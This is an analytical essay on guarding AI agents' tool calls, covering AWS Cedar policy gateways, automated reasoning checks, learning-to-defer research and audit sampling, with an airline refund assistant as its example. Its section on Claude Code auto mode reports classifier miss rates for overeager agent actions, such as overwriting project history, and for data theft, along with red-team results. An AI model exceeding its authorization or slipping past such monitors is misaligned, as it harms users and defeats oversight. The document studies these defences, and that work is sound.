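Besides misleading a customer with a wrong answer, an agent can move money by calling a tool. AWS sells a separate check for these calls. Its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway that intercepts each call and compares it with the deploying company's rules before the tool runs. The gateway is outside the agent's code, so a customer who tricks the agent into requesting a forbidden payment still won't receive it, as long as the agent has no other route to the payment system.

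Companies write these rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for deciding who may do what. A rule for the airline could look like this, with a short name in place of the gateway's full identifier:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Airline___pay_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"airline-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount <= 200 };
```

"Principal" means whoever makes the request, and this rule accepts anyone. The next two lines limit the rule to the refund tool and the airline's gateway. The last line allows the call only if the amount is €200 or less. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* builds a similar rule with a limit of $1,000, then shows that the gateway allows a refund of $500 and refuses one of $2,000.

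A company can also write rules that begin with "forbid". The gateway allows a call if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does, and blocks it otherwise. An airline investigating a fraud could stop all refunds by adding one "forbid" rule, without changing its other rules.

The distinction between proposals and premises also applies here. The amount in a call is a proposal. If the call specifies €420, the payment system would send €420, so the gateway checks the amount that would actually be paid. But if the tool also had a "reason" field and the model filled it in with "airline cancelled", that would be a premise, and a rule based on it would be only as reliable as the model. Cedar's conditions can refer to the values in the call and to the user's login details, so the airline cannot fix this with a better rule alone. It would have to build the tool so that the flight's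 status comes from the airline's records.

Even a short rule can be wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a rule meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule allows only amounts under $500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. AWS's automated tests check for rules that allow everything, refuse everything or can never take effect, and this rule does none of these. A person who compared the rule with the sentence above it could spot the error in a few seconds, which is a good argument for having people vet the rules.

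A limit on each payment also doesn't prevent four payments of €60 on the same booking. AWS has released another open-source language, Dogwood, for rules about sequences of actions, such as a cap on total spending, but someone still has to think of the sequence before writing the rule.

In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that combines these pieces. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes how a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. The software points out conflicts between rules and shows which past calls a new rule would have blocked. People then approve the rules, and the gateway applies them to each call. Later, Greenlight can suggest changes based on the agent's activity, and people review those too.

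This is close to a commercial version of the second position. If an agent has been overpaying customers for months, rules drafted from its records may allow overpayments, and reviewers would need to watch for this. Showing them which past calls a rule would block helps only if they know which of those calls were mistakes.

Delta Air Lines helped AWS develop Greenlight and plans to use it to check that agents follow the airline's policies. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that Delta's agents still work under human supervision and that the airline has built its own switch to cut off an agent whose test scores become worrying. So even a prominent early customer has not yet shown that the checker can replace human supervision.

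### What AWS claims for its checks

Many of the boldest claims for this approach come from AWS, which profits if customers believe them. Garman's main argument in December 2026 was about long tasks. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* quotes him as saying that an agent that makes a mistake on 0.1% of its steps has only "about a 35% success rate" over 1,000 steps. The figure is closer to 37% (0.999 to the power of 1,000).

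The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that a single one ruins the task. The risk is also smaller for short tasks. At the same error rate, a five-step refund would go right 99.5% of the time. A checker helps only with mistakes that break a rule. If two customers are called Silva and the agent pays the right amount to the wrong one, a rule about amounts will not catch the mistake.

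Garman also claimed that the mathematics leaves "no chance of misinterpretation". It is reasonable to claim that an agent cannot make a forbidden call through the gateway if the gateway works correctly. But a language model drafts the rules from ordinary documents and may misinterpret those documents, which is presumably why Greenlight asks people to approve the rules. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) similarly promised that the company's answer checks would "definitively verify compliance". AWS's documentation now warns that accuracy depends on how well language models translate the text.

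The cost argument is stronger. AWS's *Prove It, Part 2* describes a hypothetical start-up with 100,000 customer conversations a month. Human review, at $40 an hour and 50 conversations an hour, would cost $80,000 a month. Automated checks against one policy would cost $13.60. The comparison leaves out the cost of writing and vetting the rules, and of having people review cases the checker cannot settle. If one conversation in ten went to a reviewer, the monthly bill would be about $8,000, a tenth of the cost of reviewing everything.

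According to the same article, when the checks approved an answer as valid in a benchmark, they were right over 99% of the time. In An and colleagues' own results, that share was 94.4%. Their 99.4% figure is based on wrong approvals as a share of all cases, including the many that the checks never approved.

### LLM-Modulo and Guaranteed Safe AI

Researchers argued for this division of labour before AWS sold it. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models cannot reliably make plans or check their own, and proposed that a model suggest plans for a set of outside "critics" to test. Some critics check hard requirements, such as whether each action is possible when its turn comes, and they can guarantee a correct plan if they are sound. Others judge style or preference, and a language model may do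 that job. When a critic finds a fault, the system describes it to the model, which tries again.

Kambhampati and colleagues give people two roles. Experts help build a formal model once for each subject, and users clarify what they want once for each problem. Nobody reviews the individual suggestions. At an airline, policy staff would work on the refund rules and customers would explain their requests, but no clerk would review the checker's decision before payment.

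In their tests, GPT-4 solved 82% of problems in Blocks World, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, when a checker gave it up to 15 rounds of feedback. It solved 70% of a set of delivery problems. But when they disguised the names of the objects and actions in Blocks World, its success rate fell to about 10%. The checker kept out bad plans in every case, but it could not produce the good plans that GPT-4 failed to find.

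The claim in the title needed qualifying later in 2024, when Kambhampati's own group reported that OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, solved nearly 98% of ordinary Blocks World problems without a checker. The case for an outside check still holds, because even a good planner can't guarantee that a particular plan is correct. By 2026, pairing a language model with a checker was common in some fields. Pirzada and colleagues describe it as the dominant design in research on loop invariants, where the language model guesses and a formal tool checks the guess.

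*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, applies the idea far more ambitiously, to AI systems that act in the physical world. It calls for three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states which of those effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may show that harm is impossible or only that its probability is below some limit.

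The world model addresses the problem of false premises. VerIbMC doesn't need a separate one because the C program already specifies exactly what each line does. A refund assistant has no such specification for customers, banks and weather, so somebody has to write down how they behave. People can inspect that description and test it against events, but the proof applies to the real world only as far as the description is accurate. Critics of the proposal doubt that anyone can write an accurate enough description for a system that deals with people.

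The British government's research agency ARIA backed the idea with £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple initially led. The commercial checks of 2026 are much more limited. AWS's gateway has a specification (its Cedar rules) and a program that applies them, but no model of what happens after a call goes through. It can check that a refund is below €200, but not whether the customer's bank has already returned the same fare.

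## The case for sending people only the unsettled cases

Sending people only the cases the system cannot settle is a middle position between human approval of every case and full automation. Scott Brinker, in his newsletter chiefmartec, calls this "human at the edge". A clerk who approves every refund spends much of the day on cases the logic checker has already settled, while a checker that works alone has no fallback when it cannot translate a message.

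The arrangement works only if the system can identify which cases it has settled. A logic checker helps because it distinguishes conclusions it has proved from those that are merely possible.

### Where each verdict leads

AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends an action for each verdict on a chatbot's answer. A refund office would need to be stricter in several places because it sends money as well as text.

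| Verdict | AWS's advice for a chatbot | A route for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Send the answer and log the finding | Go ahead, if the whole message was translated |
| Invalid | Have the model rewrite the answer, and block it if that keeps failing | Return the proposal to the model, then to a clerk after three failures |
| Undetermined | Add the missing conditions or ask the customer | Look up the missing fact, or ask the customer for it |
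| Ambiguous | Ask the customer what they meant | Send the competing readings to a clerk |
| No translation | Send the answer unchecked, or use another filter | Send the message to a clerk |
| Impossible | Ask the customer to clarify, then suspect the rules | Ask once, then send the case to whoever maintains the rules |
| Too complex | Split the text up or send a standard reply | Send the case to a clerk |

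AWS suggests two to five rewrite attempts, after which the chatbot can give its best answer with a warning. The refund assistant can't attach a warning to a payment, so if the retries fail, it passes the case to a clerk. During the retries, the model may change the amount it proposes but not the premises.

AWS would ask the customer to clarify ambiguous messages, but the customer, who knows what happened, also wants the money. If she has to say whether she or the airline cancelled, she can easily guess which answer would get it for her. Along with an ambiguous verdict, the software returns up to two competing readings and examples of how they differ in practice. A clerk with these and the flight record could often decide quickly.

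Some unsettled cases can look settled. One message may produce several findings, and AWS's sample code keeps only the most severe, ranking "no translation" as milder than "valid". If a customer's claim gets a valid finding but a remark about a fake doctor's note goes untranslated, the overall result is "valid". The refund assistant therefore has to look for untranslated text separately. With some of AWS's interfaces, a request that lacks the right tags also goes through unchecked and with no error message, so the assistant should treat a missing verdict as unsettled.

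The table also lets valid refusals through. The customer who missed the funeral would get a correct refusal under Rule 2, and no clerk would hear her story unless she appealed.

#### Making the pile smaller

An airline can send fewer cases to a clerk by lowering the confidence threshold, the level of agreement the checker requires among its translating models. This produces fewer ambiguous verdicts but more wrong translations. AWS recommends improving the descriptions of the variables first. For example, the description "how long the employee has worked" may leave it unclear how to translate "two years", and adding an instruction to convert years into months removes that ambiguity. In June 2026 AWS added a tool that rewrites descriptions to reduce ambiguous results. Fewer ambiguous results need not mean fewer errors, because a badly rewritten description could lead every model to the same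 wrong translation.

Other cases are hard to translate into logic because the policy itself uses words that logic cannot define. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that removes posts that are both "hateful" and "an immediate threat". A solver can check whether both conditions are met, but a person or a model has to judge whether a post is hateful. The paper's system, Logitext, uses a language model for that judgment and a solver for the logical structure. An airline could treat "exceptional circumstances" in the same way. Fewer cases would then reach a clerk, but some of the cases marked as settled would depend on a language model's judgment.

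### When a review is worth its cost

Routing by verdict alone ignores the stakes. A valid verdict on a very large refund may still deserve a look, and an ambiguous claim for a sandwich may not. Whether to review a step depends on four quantities:

- **p** is the chance that the step is wrong.
- **L** is the loss if the error passes.
- **c** is the chance that the reviewer catches the error.
- **r** is the cost of the review.

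Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, an error survives only if the reviewer misses it, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − c) × L, but the airline also pays r. Review is therefore cheaper when

p × L > p × (1 − c) × L + r, which simplifies to **p × L × c > r**.

Suppose 2% of an airline's $2,000 refunds are wrong, a clerk catches half of the errors, and each review costs $8. The expected gain from a review is 0.02 × $2,000 × 0.5 = $20, so the airline should review these refunds. If a logic check cuts the share of wrong refunds to 0.2%, the expected gain drops to $2, which is less than the review costs, and the airline should stop reviewing them. Review breaks even when 0.8% of refunds are wrong.

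The size of the refund matters just as much. For a $240 refund, a review gains only $2.40 even at the original 2% error rate, so the rule would not send a fare like the Lisbon one to a clerk. Supporters of universal approval would have to argue that errors are more common, that clerks catch more of them, or that the loss is larger than the fare.

The value of p should also come from cases with the same verdict. If 2% of all refunds are wrong, the error rate might be 0.3% for refunds with a valid verdict and 15% for those with an ambiguous one. Using the 2% average for both groups would lead clerks to review the wrong cases.

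#### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers sometimes reject correct steps. If f is the chance of rejecting a correct step and W is the cost of each wrongful rejection, the airline should review only if p × L × c > r + (1 − p) × f × W. With f at 5% and W at $300, wrongful rejections add $14.70 to the cost of each review in the first example, bringing it to $22.70. This is more than the $20 gain, so the airline should no longer review in that case.

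The result also depends on whose losses L includes. A wrongly refused refund saves the airline money, at least until the customer complains, so an airline that counts only its own losses will find refusals hardly worth reviewing. Some harms, such as a missed funeral or the feeling that nobody listened, have no obvious monetary value. The formula also treats each error separately. If one faulty rule causes a thousand wrong payments, the clerk who catches the first can prevent the rest, which makes that review worth far more than p × L × c.

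Brinker weighs similar factors without numbers. He would spend more effort on uncertain decisions, use more experienced people where the consequences are serious, and involve people less directly in actions that are easy to undo.

### Learning when to hand over

Researchers have studied such choices for decades, mostly in classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. In selective prediction, also called learning to reject, a classifier may decline to answer. Designers track its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its selective error, the share of those answers that are wrong. They often try to minimize selective error while keeping coverage above a chosen level. AWS's confidence threshold involves the same tradeoff between coverage and error.

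Selective prediction takes no account of who gets the rejected case. Scaraggi and colleagues distinguish it from learning to defer, in which the system learns when to pass a case to a particular person. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the standard objective, which is to minimise

(chance that the system keeps the case and is wrong) + (chance that it defers and the person is wrong).

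The best policy is for the system to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right about the case as the system's best answer is. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason to defer. If the assistant is 70% likely to read a handwritten Portuguese hospital letter correctly and the clerk, who knows no Portuguese, is 60% likely, the assistant should keep the case. If the assistant is 90% likely to be right about a routine claim and the clerk is 97% likely, the assistant should defer.

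People also get tired, which most of this research ignores. Mou and colleagues mention a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy mammograms in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Their system uses a record of whether the expert was right on recent cases, and defers to the expert less when the expert's accuracy is falling. It beat standard methods at classifying images, reading chest X-rays and detecting hate speech. However, the experts were simulated. In practice, the system would have such a record for a clerk only if somebody later checked the clerk's decisions.

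The standard objective also treats a person's time as free. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, put a price on it and include the queue. Their system knows how confident the language model is in an answer and defers when

(cost of a wrong answer) × (chance of error at this confidence level) > (cost of review) + (expected cost of lengthening the queue).

Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, so this is the review rule with a perfect reviewer. A $2,000 refund with a 1% chance of error has an expected loss of $20. If the clerk is idle and a review costs $8, the case goes to the clerk. If a long queue raises the full cost to $40, the system accepts the answer. Two customers with identical claims may thus get different treatment because one wrote when the queue was long.

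The system has to learn the error rates, and it learns only from cases it defers, because nobody checks the answers it accepts. If a few early successes make a confidence level look safe, an ordinary learner may stop deferring those cases and never discover its mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore have their algorithm assume the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far, which sends more cases to experts until the record improves. They prove that the extra loss from not knowing the error rates at the start grows only logarithmically with the number of queries, provided that no confidence level lies too close to the deferral threshold.

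### A framework for combining rules and people

Most deferral systems are purely neural, so a clerk cannot read why a case arrived. Scaraggi and colleagues propose a framework, NeSy-HAIC, in which explicit rules can also govern the handover. It has two points of decision:

- An **ante hoc delegator** decides before the work starts whether a person or the AI model should do it.
- A **post hoc delegator** examines the model's output and decides whether a person needs to review it.

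People, models and delegators use the same store of rules and facts, which experts can edit. Another component proposes new rules based on past cases. A refund office could use the first delegator to send every claim involving a death straight to a clerk, and the second to send a clerk any ambiguous verdicts. Scaraggi and colleagues describe the second reviewer as "on the loop", but by Baum and Laux's test, a clerk is in the loop if the system waits for their decision.

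The first of the two use cases is semi-autonomous driving, where the ante hoc delegator gives control to the driver, the car or both. One rule gives control to the car when the driver's fatigue passes a limit. Another would give it to the driver when the car's vision system is faulty. If the driver is tired and the vision system is faulty, the two rules conflict, and designers would have to add a third option, such as stopping safely.

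The other use case is alert prioritization, for security teams that receive far more alerts than they can investigate. A model ranks each alert using a structured description of software, weaknesses and attackers. The post hoc delegator then accepts the ranking or calls an analyst, and its rules can depend on the analyst's expertise and workload. Scaraggi and colleagues compare this with an existing system that looks up known alerts in a list validated by analysts and uses a trained neural agent to decide which of the others need an expert.

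The paper does not build or test NeSy-HAIC. Its use cases show how existing designs fit into the framework, and it lists validation among the open challenges. It is still unknown whether readable handover rules lead to better decisions than a trained neural delegator.

### When the router is a neural network

Claude Code's auto mode, the most widely used system of this general kind, has no logic checker. It uses a language model to decide which of the programming agent's actions may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. Actions that only read or search run freely, as do any that the user's own narrow rules allow. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can reverse them. Everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, goes to the language model.

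The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the model reviews the same input with step-by-step reasoning and may allow the action. At both stages, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive web pages or files the agent has read, since these may contain hidden instructions.

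When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer way or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

Anthropic reported these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions allowed (52 real cases) | Data thefts allowed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
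|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most needless interruptions but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. An action is "overeager" if the agent, trying to help, goes beyond what the user authorised. The 17% miss rate for these actions is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed code has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

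Later figures are better. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a test where 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6%. If clerks caught errors at the testers' rate, reviewing the $2,000 refund would gain only $5.44, less than the $8 cost of the review, though clerks may do better. When Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, 12% got through at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic sells the product and published all these results itself. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

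Auto mode differs from the routing table in what triggers escalation. Its classifier has no equivalent of "undetermined", so it either allows an action or blocks it, and only a block can lead to a request for the user's approval. If it allows a dangerous action, the user isn't asked about it. The classifier also can't produce a proof that an auditor could check. But it can judge whether "clean up my branches" covers deleting a colleague's work, which few companies could write as a formal rule.

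### Errors that nobody escalates

The main objection to this position is that the system escalates a case only when there is a sign of doubt, such as disagreement between translations, and many errors produce no such sign. If every model misreads the Lisbon message as "the airline cancelled", the verdict is "valid" and the refund goes out. AWS warns that faulty translations can cause incorrect "valid" results as well as ambiguous ones. The verdict also doesn't show whether a rule is wrong or a customer lied.

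Suppose an airline's system approves 9,000 refunds a month automatically and sends 1,000 proposals to clerks. If 1% of the automatic approvals and 10% of the proposals sent to clerks are wrong, that makes 90 errors among the approvals and 100 among the proposals. Even if the clerks caught all 100, the other 90 would remain. The clerks would also get a misleading picture of the system, because they would never see the refunds it approves automatically.

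*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) warns that trained deferral systems may also keep cases on which the underlying model is unreliable, instead of deferring them. It recommends validating how often a system defers before relying on it. Designers can also reject inputs that look very different from the training data, even when the model is confident. This would catch some strange claims, but the Lisbon message looks ordinary.

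### Auditing a random sample

Supporters reply that people should also check a random sample of the approved cases. Because these cases are picked regardless of the system's confidence, a confident error is as likely to be checked as any correct approval.

A fairly small sample can support a useful claim about the error rate. If a share e of approvals is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen approvals contain no error is (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1%, this chance first falls below 5% at n = 299, where it is 4.95%. An airline that audits 299 randomly chosen approvals and finds no error can say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of its approvals are wrong.

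That may not be low enough to stop reviewing. In the $2,000 example, review paid for itself whenever more than 0.8% of refunds were wrong. Stricter limits need larger samples:

| Error rate to rule out | Audits needed, with no errors found |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.8% (the break-even point) | 373 |
| 0.2% (the rate assumed with the logic check) | 1,497 |

If the audit finds an error, the airline can't just add a few more cases and carry on. A plan that allows for one error from the start needs 473 audited cases to support the 1% claim. The soundness of over 99% that An and colleagues report can't replace an audit, because it is not calculated on approvals alone.

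The calculation assumes that auditors catch every error in the sample. If they catch only half, 299 clean audits show that the error rate is below 2%, and showing that it is below 1% takes 598. Auditors should therefore check more than the screen that the system produced, for example by looking up the flight, calling the hospital that wrote the letter and comparing the customer's message with the logged premises. These checks take longer than an ordinary approval, but the airline does them for only a few hundred cases.

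Audits also show whether accepted answers were right, which is feedback that Saketos and colleagues' system lacks. But they usually come after payment, and an overall error rate can obscure errors concentrated in one type of claim. If the assistant mishandles every claim involving an infant, and such claims make up 0.5% of approvals, a sample of 299 has about a 22% chance of containing none of them. The airline could audit each type of claim separately, but ten types would need 2,990 audits to support the 1% limit for each. Fraud is harder to control through audits, because someone who finds a message that passes can send it a hundred times the following week.

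## Whether ordinary language is translated faithfully into logic

As the Lisbon refund showed, a solver's guarantee covers only what happens after translation. A language model writes the premises and usually drafts the rules too, so the first question is how faithfully it translates. Faithful translation matters most to those who want the checker to decide alone and to those who would send people only the unsettled cases. Under the second approach, a confident mistranslation would count as settled, so no person would review it.

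### How a translation changes the meaning

In the formulas below, "→" means "if … then", "∧" means "and", "¬" means "not", "∀x" means "for every x", and "∃x" means "there is at least one x".

Exceptions are easy to lose, because they often appear far from the rule they modify. An and colleagues found an example when their software translated an airline's refund policy. The document begins by refusing refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and lists special cases much later. The software produced these two rules, shown here with simpler names:

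```
flight operated ∧ ¬passenger travelled → ¬refund due
boarding denied → refund due
```

If the airline turns a passenger away at the gate and the flight leaves, the two rules give opposite answers. The first rule needs a further condition:

```
flight operated ∧ ¬passenger travelled ∧ ¬boarding denied → ¬refund due
```

This error was easy to notice because the checker returned "impossible" and identified both rules. If the software had missed the second rule, nothing would have contradicted the first, and the passenger would have received a refusal with no sign of an error.

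A misplaced negation is harder to spot. Take the sentence "Some fares are not refundable". The first formula below gives its normal meaning, and the second means that no fare is refundable at all:

```
∃x (Fare(x) ∧ ¬Refundable(x))
¬∃x (Fare(x) ∧ Refundable(x))
```

Clark and Katz (2026) found in *FOL-Proof* that language models sometimes translated sentences of this form in the second way. The two formulas differ only in the position of the "¬".

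Pronouns cause a different kind of trouble. An and colleagues list them among the known causes of wrong translations but give no example, so here is an invented one: "If a passenger travels with her daughter and she falls ill, the airline refunds both fares." A model could write either of these:

```
passenger ill → refund both fares
daughter ill → refund both fares
```

A human reader might be unsure too, and the airline may have meant both. In cases like this, nobody can tell which formula is right without asking the policy's author. Clark and Katz cite audits in which up to 48% of the sentences in existing translation datasets had more than one legitimate reading.

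### What automatic tools catch

Programs reliably catch syntax errors, such as a missing bracket or a predicate that takes one argument in one place and two in another, but they often miss errors of meaning. Clark and Katz had three small open models translate 1,000 long sentences each. A parser could reject 1,288 of the 3,000 results as malformed. The other 1,712 were well formed, but only 692 matched the reference translation. About 60% of the formulas that passed the syntax check therefore differed in meaning from the reference. The sentences were deliberately hard and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so a leading model of 2026 should do much better.

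A slightly stronger test checks whether a formula can be true in some cases and false in others. A formula that fails is useless as a rule because it forbids either everything or nothing. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) applied this test to engineering requirements that its system had translated into temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually". Of the resulting formulas, 86% passed but only 28% were equivalent to the reference, so at least 58% passed without being equivalent to it.

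In one of their examples, the requirement is that a sensor must eventually calibrate after detecting an obstacle. A model that confuses the variables might instead write "always, if the car leaves its lane, the driver eventually requests control". That formula can be true and can be false, so it passes the check even though it concerns another part of the car.

### How AWS's checks performed

The most detailed public test of a commercial checker comes from AWS's own researchers. An and colleagues used 391 questions about 59 documents from ConditionalQA, a public set of questions whose answers hold only under certain conditions. They made wrong answers by altering correct ones. Removing a necessary condition gave an answer that was possible but did not follow. Other changes reversed an answer or merged contradictory conditions.

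This produced 563 cases, of which 377 should have been judged valid and 186 should not. The software judged each case three times, because language models' outputs vary from run to run, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Nobody corrected the rules that the software had drafted from the documents, so the results reflect errors in the rules as well as in the translated answers.

At the strictest setting, where all three translating models must agree, the software approved 169 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Several measures follow from those two numbers:

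| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness score: one minus false approvals as a share of all cases | 1 − 10 ÷ 1,689 | 99.4% |
| Recall: the share of right answers that the software approves | 169 ÷ 1,131 | 14.9% |
| Precision: the share of approvals that are right | 169 ÷ 179 | 94.4% |
| Share of all cases approved | 179 ÷ 1,689 | 10.6% |

The software approved about 11% of the cases, and ten of those approvals (5.6%) were wrong. Because each case ran three times, the ten false approvals could come from as few as four different cases, so the true rate is quite uncertain.

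A checker that approved nothing would get a soundness score of 100%, because it would never approve a wrong answer. One that ignored the text and approved 3% of cases at random would score about 99%, even though a third of its approvals would be wrong. An and colleagues acknowledge that the score rewards abstention, so they report recall alongside it.

The 5.6% also depends on the share of answers that are wrong, which was a third in the benchmark. If the checks behaved the same way, about 0.6% of approvals would be wrong for a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, and about 11% for one that was right half the time.

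#### Comparison with language-model judges

An and colleagues also tested language models as judges, which read the document and the answer and gave a verdict directly. The single judge in the table is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. SelfCheckGPT compares a model's answers to find inconsistencies between them. LINC, a 2023 research system, translates text into logic.

| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness score | Recall | Share of approvals that are wrong |
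|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| AWS, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| AWS, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Three judges, unanimous | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| One judge, reasoning at length | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% | 7.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 86.3% | 10.8% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 6.6% | 1.3% |

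Most of AWS's lead over the single judge in soundness comes from approving fewer answers. Randomly discarding 73% of the single judge's approvals would leave about 168 right and 13 wrong, for a soundness score of 99.2%. AWS's checks gave 169 right and 10 wrong approvals, and a difference of three wrong approvals is too small to mean much.

AWS's checks had a clearer advantage when a model kept revising its answers. An and colleagues let a model rewrite rejected answers up to ten times, using each method's feedback. The set included 14 questions that human annotators had marked as impossible to answer from the documents. AWS's checks eventually approved an answer to one of them, the panel of three judges approved answers to nine, and three other methods approved answers to all 14. The sample is small, but the result matters for a refund assistant that retries, because each new attempt is another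 chance for a wrong answer to be approved.

#### The case for caution

An and colleagues argue that in regulated industries a false approval is far worse than a false rejection. A chatbot that wrongly tells customers they qualify for an interest-free loan does harm at scale, whereas a rejected answer can go back to the model or on to a human agent. They say operators with thousands of conversations a day want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval, which the soundness score measures.

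They also report that rejected answers can often be revised to pass the check. On policies from six businesses, after people had vetted the rules, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers with a valid verdict from 9% to 46%. The checker itself gave those verdicts, so we can't tell from the increase how many of the new approvals were right.

This defence is reasonable for a chatbot, which can try again, but weaker for an airline that hopes to reduce its clerks' workload. At a recall of 14.9%, about 85 of every 100 correct refund proposals would need a retry or a person. Vetting the rules should improve recall, but even a much higher recall would leave a lot of work.

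#### What "up to 99%" counts

AWS's marketing uses a similar number in looser terms. The launch post was titled *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). A few months later, *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" without defining the measure. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated "up to 99% accuracy".

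Accuracy normally means the share of all decisions that are right. At the benchmark's strictest setting, the software correctly approved 169 cases and correctly withheld approval from 548, so its accuracy was 42.4%. "Detecting correct responses" sounds more like recall, the share of correct responses that the software approves, which was 14.9%. Only the soundness score was near 99%, so the slogan probably refers to that score or to another test.

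An and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of their paper that existing approaches could not reach 99% soundness. The later version lists LINC at 99.9%. LINC reached that figure by approving only 76 cases, and it failed to produce a usable translation in 696 others.

### When translators make the same mistake

AWS guards against mistranslation mainly by checking whether several models agree, which An and colleagues call redundant translation. Suppose each of three models errs 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three err together in 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125% of cases, or one in 8,000, and even then they might disagree because their errors differ. If their errors share a cause, such as a misleading description of a variable, all three can err together in up to 5% of cases. At that rate, the extra translations don't reduce the risk of error.

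Real systems fall somewhere in between, but even a small share of common errors makes the calculation unreliable. If a fifth of each model's errors come from a common cause, all three models err together about 1% of the time, which is 80 times the rate for independent errors.

The AWS benchmark gives a rough measure of whether translation errors are independent. With one translation, the software approved 27 of the 558 decisions that it should have rejected, or 4.8%. Three independent translations with that error rate would all approve the same wrong answer in about 0.011% of cases, or about 0.06 of the 558 decisions. When all three translations had to agree, the software approved ten. Some of these may come from faults in the drafted rules, which all three translations rely on, and some questions are harder than others for any model. The ten cases therefore do not isolate the models' shared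 misreadings, but they do show that errors in the system as a whole are far from independent. Requiring agreement also removed 148 of the 317 correct approvals.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, counted shared errors more directly. They had one model extract facts from contracts twice, and looked at cases where both runs led to the same answer. That answer was wrong in 252 cases with a DeepSeek model and in 128 with a model called Seed. The paper's other figures imply that when the two runs agreed, about 14% of DeepSeek's answers and 13% of Seed's were wrong. Two runs of one model probably share more errors than two different models do, so AWS's mixture of models should produce fewer shared errors.

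Different models can still share a bias. Clark and Katz asked models from the Qwen, Mistral and Phi families to judge formulas, half of which contained one deliberate error. On long sentences, the Qwen model rejected 49.9% of the faulty formulas, but a majority vote of the three models rejected only 26.8%, because the other two often accepted faulty formulas and outvoted it. AWS's default rule is safer than a majority vote because a single differing translation prevents approval.

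Li and colleagues also show mathematically why more votes do not remove shared errors. Let β be the share of questions on which the runs tend towards the same wrong answer. On those questions, each run gives that answer with a probability of at least 1 − σ, where σ is below ½. On all other questions, each run is right with a probability of at least ½ + δ. If k runs vote, and their remaining errors are independent, the chance that a majority gives a wrong answer lies between these limits:

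```
lower limit:  β × (1 − e^(−2k(½ − σ)²))
upper limit:  β + e^(−2kδ²)
```

As the number of votes, k, grows, both bounds on the error rate approach β. If β is 1%, σ is 0.05 and δ is 0.45, the error rate is between just under 1% and 1.23% with fifteen votes, and would still be 1% with a thousand.

### Checking a translation against a grammar

A second opinion is worth more if it comes from a source that makes different mistakes. FOL-Proof, the system that Clark and Katz built, gets its second opinion from a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand. It checks a translation in four steps:

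1. A language model translates a sentence into a formula.
2. A parser uses the grammar to find the possible structures of the sentence, and another program works out the different ways its parts can combine.
3. A fixed procedure turns each of these readings into a formula.
4. A solver looks for a situation in which the model's formula and a reading would differ. If there is none, the two are equivalent.

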